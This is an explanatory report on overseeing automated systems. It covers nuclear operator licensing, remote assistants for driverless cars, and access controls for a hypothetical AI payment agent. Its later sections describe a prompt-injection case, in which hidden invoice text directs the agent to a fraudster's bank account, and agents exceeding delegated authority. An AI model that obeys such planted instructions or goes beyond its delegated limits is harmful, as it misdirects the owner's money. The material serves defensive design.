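Section 53.740 also repeats the emergency rule and lets a generally licensed operator approve a departure from a technical specification at a self-reliant plant. This permission is harder to justify than the rest of the lighter licence. The NRC accepts less scrutiny of these operators because the safety analysis shows the plant can manage without them, but a departure may take the plant outside the conditions the analysis covered.

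### Objections to the lighter licence

One commenter wanted operators at self-reliant plants to have individual licences and medical checks like those of other reactor operators. The NRC answered that these operators do hold licences, and that their medical requirements can be lighter because they have no role in carrying out safety functions. This reasoning depends on the plant's safety analysis being complete. If the analysis has missed a kind of accident, the operators whom the NRC has checked least may have to deal with it.

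The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, argued that new designs no longer need a shift technical advisor and that engineering expertise should not require a four-year degree. The NRC agreed that the engineering expert does not have to be on shift, or even on site, but kept the degree requirement because a situation might arise that neither training nor procedures cover.

Other commenters thought the lighter licence was still too heavy. One argued that requiring simulators for operators with no safety function was excessive, and proposed moving them into the training rules for ordinary plant staff. Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor company, wanted the NRC to accept plants' own certification of their operators. The NRC replied that ordinary staff training doesn't need its approval, and that the Atomic Energy Act requires it to set uniform conditions for licensing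 operators. This settles the legal question but gives little evidence on whether the extra requirements prevent accidents.

The Nuclear Energy Institute also doubted that the new licence saved enough work to be worth adopting. The NRC replied that the licence doesn't require medical checks, application forms or advance approval of each examination, and estimated that it would save a plant about $2 million.

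The institute also wanted plants to qualify if they could go a fixed time, such as 72 hours, without human action. The NRC refused because the right period would depend on the design, and because a plant has to reach a defined safe end state without human action to qualify. If a plant needs human action after 72 hours, the person who takes it still has to be competent.

A separate commenter asked the NRC to name digital software and controls among the ways of meeting the fourth criterion. The NRC declined, saying that the criterion calls for highly robust protection, such as a reactor's inherent physical behaviour or barriers engineered against human error. Elsewhere in its replies, it allows applicants to use automation to meet the criteria, but having software isn't enough to show that a plant meets them. The NRC told another commenter that the deciding factor was whether safety relies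 on the operator, rather than how autonomous the plant is.

One comment about who should be in charge proposed a single manager on each shift with authority over everyone operating the plant, much like an aircraft's captain. The NRC considered this too restrictive for designs that may divide the work differently. Another comment described unlicensed staff choosing between preset operating modes. The NRC said this might be acceptable if those staff didn't touch the controls and a licensed operator monitored the plant whenever their actions could affect reactivity. An unqualified person could then redirect the system within limits that qualified people had set.

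The Nuclear Energy Institute also asked for licences that cover every reactor of a given design. The NRC will let one licence cover several comparable reactors run by the same company, even at different sites. It refused to go further because two companies may run the same design with different procedures, training and technical specifications.

These rules may soon change. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) proposes a separate Part 57 for very small reactors, with its own section on operator licensing. A presidential order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final rule. The NRC has also proposed a broader overhaul of its licensing and oversight regulations, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*.

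A company could grade its AI overseers' credentials in the same way, by asking what would happen if the overseer did nothing or did the wrong thing. Suppose the furniture maker's bank refuses any transfer that doesn't match an approved order, and neither the agent nor the accounts staff can change that check. The $480,000 transfer would fail even if the clerk missed it, so the clerk would need only brief training and a pause button. If the clerk can switch the check off, the company is relying on the clerk's judgement again and should test that judgement. The check also has to be separate from the agent. Reactor designers can use well-understood physics to work through a long list of possible accidents, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a general-purpose AI agent can fail.

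## Who may direct a driverless car from a distance

When a driverless car reaches a situation its software can't handle, it usually stops and contacts a person in an office that may be hundreds of miles away. California sets stricter requirements for that person if they drive the car remotely than if they only advise it. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised these rules on 28 April 2026, in the most significant update since it first permitted driverless testing in 2018.

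### Remote drivers and remote assistants

The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a remote driver as someone outside the driver's seat who does all or part of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, alerts it that it needs to stop safely, or gives it new goals. Both must be able to immobilise the car and bring it to a controlled stop in its path.

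For cars in testing, the two jobs have these requirements:

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | Valid for that type of vehicle and held for at least three years | Valid, with no minimum period |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No set standard |
| State permit | An individual Remote Driver Permit | None |
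| Training | The company trains, tests and certifies the person for each driving task | The company trains, tests and certifies the person for each type of request |

Certifying remote assistants by type of request is narrower than giving a pilot a type rating. A new assistant could start by checking whether a passenger has left the car, and later qualify to suggest a route around a crashed lorry. But the company sets the tests and decides who passes, as it would for drone flight coordinators under the FAA's proposal. The DMV receives a description of the training course but doesn't examine the staff.

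The DMV told the California State Assembly that a foreign driving licence meets the licence requirement, so companies can put these staff abroad. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for no more than 11 hours within a 14-hour shift, but remote drivers of ordinary cars have no such limit.

The lighter rules for assistants make sense if the car can catch their mistakes. The NRC used similar reasoning when it created a lighter licence for reactor operators, but it also required plants to show that credible human errors couldn't disable the safety features. California asks companies for a broad safety case, including how they train remote staff, but the rules for assistants don't require proof that the car will reject a wrong answer.

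### What seven companies told a senator

No federal standards cover remote assistance. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they run it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports large differences in where staff work and how long signals take to reach them. (A millisecond, or ms, is a thousandth of a second.)

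| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with a physical disability | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given |
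| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Local to where the person works | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst |

The companies also differ in the experience they require and the hours their staff work. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, requires five years of driving history and a clean record, and its staff work 12-hour shifts (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Its trainees pass a simulator assessment, then help real vehicles on private roads, and then on public roads under supervision. Motional's training takes about 60 days. None of the companies offered evidence that its choices produce better advice.

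All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests means little because the car resolves the vast majority before anyone answers. May Mobility said the figures weren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Both objections have some force, but they are reasons to count more carefully. A company could publish how often staff answered, how often the answer changed what the car did, and how often the answer was wrong. Without those figures, outsiders cannot estimate an assistant's error rate or judge whether stricter qualifications would reduce it.

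Motional reported that about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles in 2022, compared with about 6% by early 2026. This suggests that the cars got better at passing obstacles, but the figure is partial, because a share of requests can fall even while the total number rises.

California's new reports probably won't fill the gap. Companies must now report each "immobilisation", which the California DMV defines as a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, in person or remotely. A stop doesn't count if an assistant's advice gets the car moving again.

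Most of the companies told Markey that their staff can't drive the cars remotely, but Tesla's can. According to Tesla's letter, remote driving is a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can start only when the car is stationary. The speed limit is normally 2 miles per hour, rising to 10 if the car's own system grants direct access. Tesla's operators must have held a US licence for three years, have a clean driving record and have passed a drug test. These requirements are close to California's for remote drivers.

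Much of the safety here depends on the speed limit. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and about 4 metres at 30. Tesla says it checks connection quality before accepting a command. It gave Markey no delay figures, although delay matters most for its staff.

A tenth of a second matters much less for remote assistants. Waymo says an assistant typically takes a few seconds to look at the scene and answer, and the car keeps control during that time. The extra 100 milliseconds from Waymo's overseas centres is a small part of that. Markey's argument about licences is better, since someone who learned to drive in the Philippines hasn't necessarily studied when a driver in Texas must stop for a school bus. A company could deal with that by testing overseas staff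 on the traffic laws of each state they serve.

In March the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill covering where remote staff work, their qualifications, connection delays and reporting. He doesn't appear to have introduced it since. He also asked the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to investigate.

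### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

Waymo wrote in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistants only answer questions from the cars, which can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. About half the assistants were in the Philippines. Waymo checks their driving and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and assesses their colour vision and spatial recognition.

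Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if all of them were always busy. Waymo's cars therefore do nearly all their driving without human advice, which supports the company's main claim. These figures don't measure how much of that time went to difficult decisions.

One remote assistant can cover about 43 cars because nobody watches any car continuously. The car's software must detect when the car needs help and request it. If the software is wrong but assigns high confidence to its decision, it may never send a request, and then even a better-qualified assistant would have no chance to step in.

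Waymo reserves harder cases for its Event Response Team, its most senior assistants, who are all in the United States. They handle collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. Specially trained members can also use a tool that moves a stopped car from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder, at 2 miles per hour and with the wheels at fixed angles. Waymo said in its letter that nobody had yet used the tool outside training. Waymo doesn't regard this as remote driving, but California's definition covers anyone who performs even part of the driving in real time. An assistant using the tool there might therefore need a remote driver's permit.

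### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

The car then sent Waymo's remote staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). As of April, the board had not determined the probable cause and still listed the case as ongoing in *Automated Driving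 Systems Investigations*.

Waymo already knew that its cars had trouble with school buses. It had recalled them in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped buses since the start of the school year, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). The recall updated the software of 3,067 cars. Another Waymo car reportedly passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*).

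In his report, Markey asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated information. The assistant was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error. Delay is also an unlikely cause, because the car was standing still and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove off. The NTSB hasn't said whether the assistant held a US licence, but a licence seems to offer limited protection, since five other vehicles passed the same bus, presumably with licensed drivers.

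The car also acted on the wrong answer despite the safeguard the companies rely on. All seven told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo says its software refuses an unsafe path, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it. Such a check looks for things the car might hit. In Austin, the assistant gave the car false information about the bus's signals, and the path may have looked clear. The car could have passed a collision check and still broken the law that protects a child who steps out from behind the bus.

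Whether the car should have rejected the answer depends partly on the probability its software gave to the signals being active, which Waymo and the NTSB haven't disclosed. Suppose that probability was 90%, and that assistants get this question wrong 5% of the time. A "No" is 19 times as likely when the signals are off as when they are on, so the odds that they are on fall from 9:1 to 9:19. That leaves a 32% chance that children are boarding under active signals. If the software had started at 50%, the chance after the answer would be 5%.

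These figures are invented, but in both cases the car should have waited. Even a 5% chance is too high when a mistake could kill a child and the car can wait until the bus leaves. The car could also have asked a second assistant without showing them the first answer. It should need much more support for a reply that sends it past a school bus than for one that keeps it stationary.

Too much caution about assistants' answers is also a problem, because the car will sit in traffic even when the answer is correct. Waymo could limit the extra caution to questions where a wrong "No" might be fatal, such as those about school buses, railway crossings and people in the road. This would deal with one narrow kind of bad advice, but it would not settle when AI systems in general should refuse human instructions.

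### Germany and the United Kingdom

Under 2021 amendments to Germany's Road Traffic Act, a driverless vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself in a safe state and propose manoeuvres to a "technical supervisor". The supervisor, who must be a natural person, can approve a manoeuvre or deactivate the driving system. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a safe state.

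That rule might not have stopped the Austin car. A vehicle has to detect danger before it can refuse, and it may not detect any if it has accepted a false answer about the signals. A 2022 German ordinance also sets technical qualifications for supervisors.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 focuses on the company that operates the vehicle. It lets ministers create a licence for operators of vehicles that travel with nobody aboard responsible for driving. The licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, and must be reputable, financially sound and competent. The Act leaves most of the detail, including any qualifications for individual staff, to regulations.

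Licensing individuals makes it easier to check whether the person giving instructions is competent. Licensing a company lets a regulator also check whether enough people are on duty and whether the software reports its problems. The Austin error was one assistant's mistake, so individual testing might have caught it, but staffing matters more when a whole fleet stops at once.

### Orders from police and firefighters

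A remote staff large enough for an ordinary day can be too small when one event leaves many cars needing help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to have cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Two months later, Waymo had 70 assistants on duty worldwide. If that many had all been available to help in San Francisco during the power cut, each would have had about 23 stops to handle.

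Since July 2026, California has given people outside the companies more power over driverless cars. Companies must answer a dedicated emergency phone line within 30 seconds, and officials near a car must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through a voice link. The remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

An emergency official can also send a "geofencing message" identifying an area that driverless cars must leave or avoid. The company then has two minutes to send the instruction to its fleet. The California DMV sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car stuck behind a fire engine, for example, may take longer than two minutes. The official decides how long the order lasts and can extend it.

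The officials who may give this order include dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews. They don't need a qualification in driverless cars. Their authority comes from their job and their knowledge of the emergency, and the company's staff and software determine how to carry it out. This division is sensible because the firefighter knows which street must be clear and the company knows where its cars are. An unnecessary order usually sends some passengers on a detour.

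California also requires remote staff to obey the police officer at a traffic stop and not to move the car unless the officer tells them to. An officer standing in the road can see more than an assistant looking through the car's cameras, and deciding in advance whose order takes priority prevents the sort of conflict that led to the collision at Überlingen.

Moving a driverless car by hand requires more knowledge than ordering it to leave. California doesn't require these cars to have controls that let an outsider move them, but a company that installs such controls must train police and firefighters to use them and allow them to do so in an emergency. A state bill described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), as it stood in April 2026, would require an emergency steering wheel that trained responders could use. Remote staff would need California licences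 and would have to work in the United States, with at least one remote worker for every three passenger cars. For Waymo's fleet of 3,000, that would mean 1,000 people on duty instead of 70.

The bill's staffing ratio would help in a blackout but leave most of the required staff idle at other times. A rule based on response times, such as the 30-second phone line, is easier to defend, as long as companies must meet it even when hundreds of cars stop at once. The bill would also require a technician to reach an accident within ten minutes. Driverless-car companies objected that some California highway exits are more than 60 miles apart.

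Federal law may settle some of this. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would allow some vehicles without manual controls and would override state rules on driverless cars. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a separate bill to set national standards for keeping the cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

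A criminal could also send a false order to clear an area, to divert a passenger's car or cause a traffic jam. Under California's rules, once an agency tells a company that it wants to begin sending geofencing messages, the company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to start. That gives both sides time to agree on how the company will recognise a genuine order. During an emergency, the company has two minutes to check the sender and instruct its fleet.

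## Granting and limiting override power through access controls

Even when a company knows who sent an order to its AI system, software still has to decide whether that person may give it. Role-based access control decides this based on the person's role. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) formally defined the method. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) refined it into a draft standard for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

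### Users, roles and permissions

Suppose Ana and Ben both work in accounts at the furniture company. Either may pause the payment agent, but only Ana may refuse a payment.

| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *U* | Users | Ana, Ben |
| *R* | Roles | Employee, Veto clerk |
| *P* | Permissions | Pause the agent, refuse a payment |
| *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R* | User assignment: who holds which role | (Ana, Employee), (Ana, Veto clerk), (Ben, Employee) |
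| *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R* | Permission assignment: what each role allows | (pause, Employee), (refuse, Veto clerk) |

*U* × *R* is every possible pairing of a user with a role, and *UA* is the subset the company has approved. If Ana moves to the sales department, an administrator deletes the pair (Ana, Veto clerk) from *UA* and changes nothing else. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations which found that a role's permissions change more slowly than its membership.

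When Ana logs in, she opens a session *s* and chooses which of her roles to activate. She can activate only roles she holds:

roles(*s*) ⊆ {*r* : (user(*s*), *r*) ∈ *UA*}

The session then has every permission attached to an active role:

permissions(*s*) = {*p* : (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some *r* in roles(*s*)}

Ana can therefore leave the Veto clerk role off while she reads her email. If a malicious attachment hijacks that session, the attacker can pause the agent but can't refuse payments.

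### Role hierarchies and separation of duty

Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In a hospital, a physician can do everything the general role of health-care provider allows, and more. Formally, *r*₁ ≥ *r*₂ means that *r*₁ has all the permissions of *r*₂, and that everyone authorised for *r*₁ is also authorised for *r*₂.

Role hierarchies save administrators work, but they are risky for override powers. If the finance director's role sits above the Veto clerk role, the director inherits the power to refuse payments without ever having used the agent. Sandhu and colleagues describe private roles, whose permissions don't pass upwards. They devised these roles to let engineers keep unfinished work from their supervisors, but they would also stop people from acquiring override powers by promotion.

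The NIST proposal writes a separation-of-duty rule as a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least two. Under static separation of duty, nobody may hold *n* or more of the roles in the set. For every user *u*:

|{*r* ∈ *rs* : (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA*}| < *n*

With the set {Order timber, Approve payments} and *n* = 2, whoever orders the timber can't also approve the payment. In a looser example from Ferraiolo and colleagues, a company has four purchasing roles and nobody may hold three of them. If the roles form a hierarchy, inherited roles also count toward the limit.

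Dynamic separation of duty lets one person hold conflicting roles but not activate them together. For every session *s*:

|roles(*s*) ∩ *rs*| < *n*

A shop might let one employee work as both a cashier and a supervisor, who approves corrections to a cashier's drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first leave the cashier role by closing their drawer.

Neither rule is enough to ensure that two engineers agree before anyone changes the agent's settings. Both engineers hold the same role, so there is no conflict between roles. If the company created separate roles for proposing and approving changes, the dynamic rule would still let one engineer propose a change, log out and return to approve it. The software has to record who proposed each change and reject that person's approval. Sandhu and colleagues say that role-based access control doesn't directly control such sequences of steps,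 though other controls can be built on top of it. They also warn that separation fails if one person has two user accounts.

An administrator who can edit *UA* could get around all these rules. Sandhu and colleagues therefore keep administrative permissions separate from ordinary ones, and a company can bar any one person from holding both. The furniture company's IT administrator could then make someone else a veto clerk but couldn't take the role personally.

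### What a role does not prove

The pair (Ana, Veto clerk) records that somebody gave Ana the role, but not whether she can recognise a bad payment or has seen the agent since its last update. Sandhu and colleagues distinguish competence from authority. Their example is a woman who could head several departments but has been assigned to only one. A role can represent either competence or authority, and the software treats both kinds of role alike.

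The closest thing to a competence check in these access control models is the prerequisite role, which a person must hold before receiving another role. The company could require everyone to hold a "Trained on the payment agent" role before becoming a veto clerk. But someone has to remember to remove the training role when the training goes out of date. The models also leave out duties, so the company can use them to permit Ana to refuse a payment but not to require her to look at it.

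The missing condition is easy to add. A person should be able to activate an override role only with an unexpired credential for that system and version. For user *u*, role *r*, system *a*, version *v* and time *t*, the software would allow activation only if:

1. (*u*, *r*) ∈ *UA*; and
2. *u* has a credential that covers *r*, *a* and *v*, and expires after *t*.

In the NIST proposal, the function AddActiveRole activates a role, so the training check naturally belongs there. The software should repeat the check in CheckAccess, which decides whether a session may perform a particular operation. Otherwise, if Ana activated her role at nine and the provider replaced the model at eleven, she could still veto payments that afternoon with training for the old version.

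Under this condition, an update could invalidate every clerk's credential at once. The company should keep the old version running until enough people have qualified on the new one. If the provider doesn't allow that, the company can list minor updates that existing credentials still cover, or pause the agent. Stopping the agent should never depend on the credential check.

### Attribute-based access control

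Attribute-based access control can express the credential condition directly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes it as evaluating attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment. When a clerk vetoes a payment, the clerk is the subject, the payment is the object, and the environment includes the time and the agent's current version. A single rule could allow the veto if the clerk's credential covers that version and hasn't expired, and if the clerk didn't request the payment.

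A company that uses only roles has to build facts such as the agent's version and the payment limit into the roles themselves. With three override powers, four versions and three payment limits, it could need 36 roles. If it uses attributes instead, it needs three rules, one for each power, and a change of version updates every access decision at once.

Attribute rules are harder to review than roles. The NIST proposal requires a function that lists everyone assigned to a role, so an auditor can quickly see who the veto clerks are. To find out who can veto a payment under an attribute rule, the auditor may have to test the rule for every employee, and the answer could change the next day. The rule also depends on accurate records, because if the training department enters the wrong expiry date, the software will enforce it.

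The furniture company would do best to combine the methods, using roles to record whom it has appointed and attributes to check whether that person may act now. For the attributes, it could use Next Generation Access Control, a standard that can change permissions automatically in response to events such as a software update. The NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard as suitable for AI agents.

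### A policy for the invoice agent

The furniture company could write its policy like this:

| Override | Who may use it | Credential | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Any employee | None | The stop also holds any transfer the bank has not yet released |
| Veto | A trained clerk | Current training on this version | The clerk did not request the payment |
| Redirect | A certified supervisor | Current certificate for this version | The supervisor did not place the order, and the new amount matches the invoice |
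| Reconfigure | Two engineers together | Current certificates for both | One proposes the change and the other approves it, and neither can pay suppliers |

Anyone may stop the agent, because a mistaken stop does little harm here. Only a certified supervisor may restart it. When a person takes over from the agent, the company can apply the payment rules it had before it used the agent. It must also block the agent from paying the same invoice again.

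Suppose the agent queues the $480,000 transfer at 4:40 on a Friday afternoon, and the bank will release it at 4:50. Ben notices the amount at 4:43. He has no override credential, so he presses stop. The software cuts the agent off from the bank and puts the queued transfer on hold. Without the hold, the bank would still release the transfer at 4:50, even with the agent switched off.

Ana tries to cancel the payment, but the software blocks her because her training covers version 6 and the agent has been running version 7 since Wednesday. In version 7, a cancelled payment goes back into the queue unless the clerk also marks the invoice as disputed. Ana takes a short test on the changes, then cancels the payment at 5:10 and marks the invoice. Without the new training, she might have cancelled the payment without marking the invoice, and the agent would have sent it again after the restart.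 She misses the bank's deadline because of the test, but this does no harm because Ben has already stopped the agent.

The purchasing manager knows the right amount is $48,000 and holds a supervisor's certificate. The software still rejects his instruction because he ordered the timber. A check on roles alone would have accepted it. He confirms the figure to the accounts supervisor, who had no part in the order and can give the instruction once the agent is running again.

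On Monday an engineer finds that the invoice showed the total as "48,000.0" and the agent dropped the decimal point. She proposes a check that compares every payment with the purchase order. A second engineer tests it on a copy of the agent and approves it. The accounts supervisor then restarts the agent and tells it to pay $48,000. The finance director receives a record of every step but doesn't have to approve any of them.

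### Emergency access in hospitals

If the only certified supervisor is ill, somebody else may need to redirect the agent. Hospitals have long dealt with this problem, because a doctor may urgently need the records of a patient whom the system doesn't list as hers. Many hospital systems have a "break the glass" function for such cases. The American Medical Association's *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* explains that users must authenticate again and give a specific reason before the record opens, and that security or compliance staff monitor each use.

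People often use emergency overrides when there is no emergency. Australia's national health record lets patients restrict who can see their information, and health workers can override those restrictions when there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. In a 2019 audit, the Australian National Audit Office found that monthly use of this override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The patient had set restrictions in only 8.2% of cases. Most of the other users had therefore overridden a record they could already see, which looks more like confusion than snooping. The auditors suggested more training.

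The agency running the system asked for a written explanation each time a health provider used emergency access, but some providers never replied. Some replies suggested that the provider might have broken the law, but nobody had reported those cases to the privacy regulator by the time of the audit. The agency had a procedure for monitoring emergency access but none for dealing with the replies. Emergency access was used about seven times a day across the whole country, so the agency could have followed up every case.

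*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) examined a hospital records system in which staff used the exception so often and so widely that it became routine. The logs were so large, and the recorded reasons so uninformative, that auditors could not realistically search them for misuse. *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals* notes that staff in many departments need patient data for reasons the records don't make obvious, which also makes misuse hard to detect. Payments are easier to review because the reviewer can compare each one with an invoice.

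Frequent emergency access can also be a sign that the normal procedure is too slow. Many hospitals keep medicines in computerised cabinets, and an override lets a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, links unnecessary overrides to unclear rules, insufficient training and queues. One suggested remedy is for doctors to write prescriptions in time. Likewise, if the furniture company's agent pays bills until eight but every supervisor leaves at five, staff will soon use emergency access every evening. The company should change the agent's hours or the supervisors'.

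Quick follow-up seems to discourage misuse. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a 2018 trial involving 444 hospital employees who had opened patient records without permission. Of the 219 who were emailed a warning the same day, 4 (2%) did it again, compared with 90 (40%) of the 225 who weren't warned. The trial wasn't randomised, and it concerned unauthorised access rather than misuse of an emergency function. The effect on emergency overrides could therefore be smaller, but the difference was large and an automatic email costs almost nothing.

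When granting emergency access to the invoice agent, the company should relax its rule about roles before its rule about competence. It could give a certified supervisor from another branch the local role for 30 minutes, with a $10,000 limit. The software would notify the finance director immediately, and someone else would review the case the next working day. If nobody certified is available, the agent can stay paused.

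### Taking permission away quickly

A company also has to remove override permissions quickly, for example when it dismisses a supervisor or discovers that someone has stolen an engineer's password. Under the formal definition, deleting a pair from *UA* should end that role in every open session, because a session can contain only roles the user still holds. But if the actual software checks roles only at login, a supervisor dismissed at noon could keep redirecting payments until she logs out.

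The company can limit the delay by issuing permissions that last 15 minutes and renewing them automatically while the person remains entitled to them. A revoked permission then works for at most 15 minutes. Shorter permissions are safer but depend more heavily on the server that renews them. If that server fails, nobody can veto or redirect, which is another reason the stop button should work without it.

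Dynamic separation of duty also helps because it makes people drop one role before taking up another. Ferraiolo and colleagues call the general aim "timely revocation of trust", meaning a permission shouldn't outlast the task that required it.

### When the agent acts for someone else

An AI agent uses authority that people have given it. Surapani and colleagues divide those involved into five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it creates, and the tools they use. In the furniture company, a clerk might ask the agent to pay the week's bills within limits the company has set. The agent has a sub-agent read the invoices, then sends instructions to the bank. The bank sees a valid login but can't tell from it whether anyone asked for this particular payment.

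An AI agent can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it. A fraudster could send a company an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use a new bank account. The fraudster has no permission to move the company's money, but the agent does. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that software outside the model should treat every tool call as a request, which it checks and can refuse.

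To check a request, that software needs a precise description of what the user delegated. "Clear this week's bills" is too vague to enforce. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act on a person's behalf, can limit a program to a category such as sending email, but an ordinary OAuth permission doesn't specify the task or the recipients. Surapani and colleagues propose an "authorization envelope", a record of the permitted operations, objects, recipients and period. It also records how far the agent may pass on its authority. For the weekly bills, the envelope might let the agent pay approved suppliers up to $50,000 per invoice until 5 p.m. on Friday, and let a sub-agent read invoices but not pay them.

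Authority should shrink each time someone passes it on. If *A* stands for the set of actions that each party may take in the task, then:

*A*(sub-agent) ⊆ *A*(agent) ⊆ *A*(user) ∩ *A*(company)

The agent can do only what both the clerk and the company's policy allow. In practice, authority can grow when the agent delegates work. The main agent may give a sub-agent full access to the bank but only a summary of the task, leaving it with more power and less information than it needs.

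Checking each action separately also misses harm that builds up over many actions. Forty payments of $12,000 would each pass a $50,000 limit but total $480,000. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems. A daily limit on total payments would catch this case, but it wouldn't stop an agent with permission to read customer files and send email from leaking the files by email.

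Delegation also complicates separation of duty. If the agent runs under Ana's login, it has her role as a veto clerk and may be able to approve its own payments. Its actions would also look like hers in the log. The agent therefore needs its own identity, with no override roles, linked to the person who gave it the task. For simplicity, Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being, but they noted that the concept could extend to autonomous agents.

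Revocation has to cover the agent as well as the people. Surapani and colleagues give an agent's identity four states: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspending the agent ends its authority but keeps the records that investigators will need. Reasons to revoke its authority include the end of the task, a changed model or prompt, a leaked password, unusual behaviour and signs of hidden instructions. Revocation also has to cover every sub-agent, and notice of it may be slow to reach programs at other companies.

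### What an approver should see

A person approving a payment needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent's summary. If hidden text in an invoice has misled the agent, its summary may repeat the false information. The approval screen should show the invoice beside the purchase order, with the supplier's bank account and the date it last changed. It should also show who gave the agent the task, which documents led it to propose this payment, how much time is left to decide, and what happens if the approver does nothing.

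The approval should apply only to the exact payment on the screen. If the agent changes the amount or the account afterwards, the software should require a new approval. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, can carry these details for a single transaction. Like other permission systems, it can't verify that the approver read them.

The owner of the money or data should give fresh approval when the agent is about to go beyond what the owner originally agreed to. For the invoice agent, that would include:

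- paying a new supplier, or an existing supplier at a new bank account
- exceeding the payment limit or continuing after the deadline
- using a tool that it has gained since the owner's approval, or one whose description has changed
- giving a sub-agent the power to pay
- retrying a payment that someone has vetoed

Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring new approval or tighter limits when an agent's tools change or when it delegates to sub-agents. An agent that could only read a calendar might gain access to payments without anyone changing its code. They cite a study that counted 177,436 tools in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

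Asking for approval too often is also dangerous, because a finance director who receives 200 requests a day will probably stop reading them. Routine payments that match an approved order and go to a known account can proceed under the original approval, which leaves the director time to review the unusual ones.

### Work on standards

Standards for agents' identity and authority are still at an early stage. In July 2026, the Singapore Consensus published a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles, including least privilege, traceable identity and interruptibility. They write that governance mechanisms for agents are only beginning to emerge and that the evidence behind the principles is uneven.

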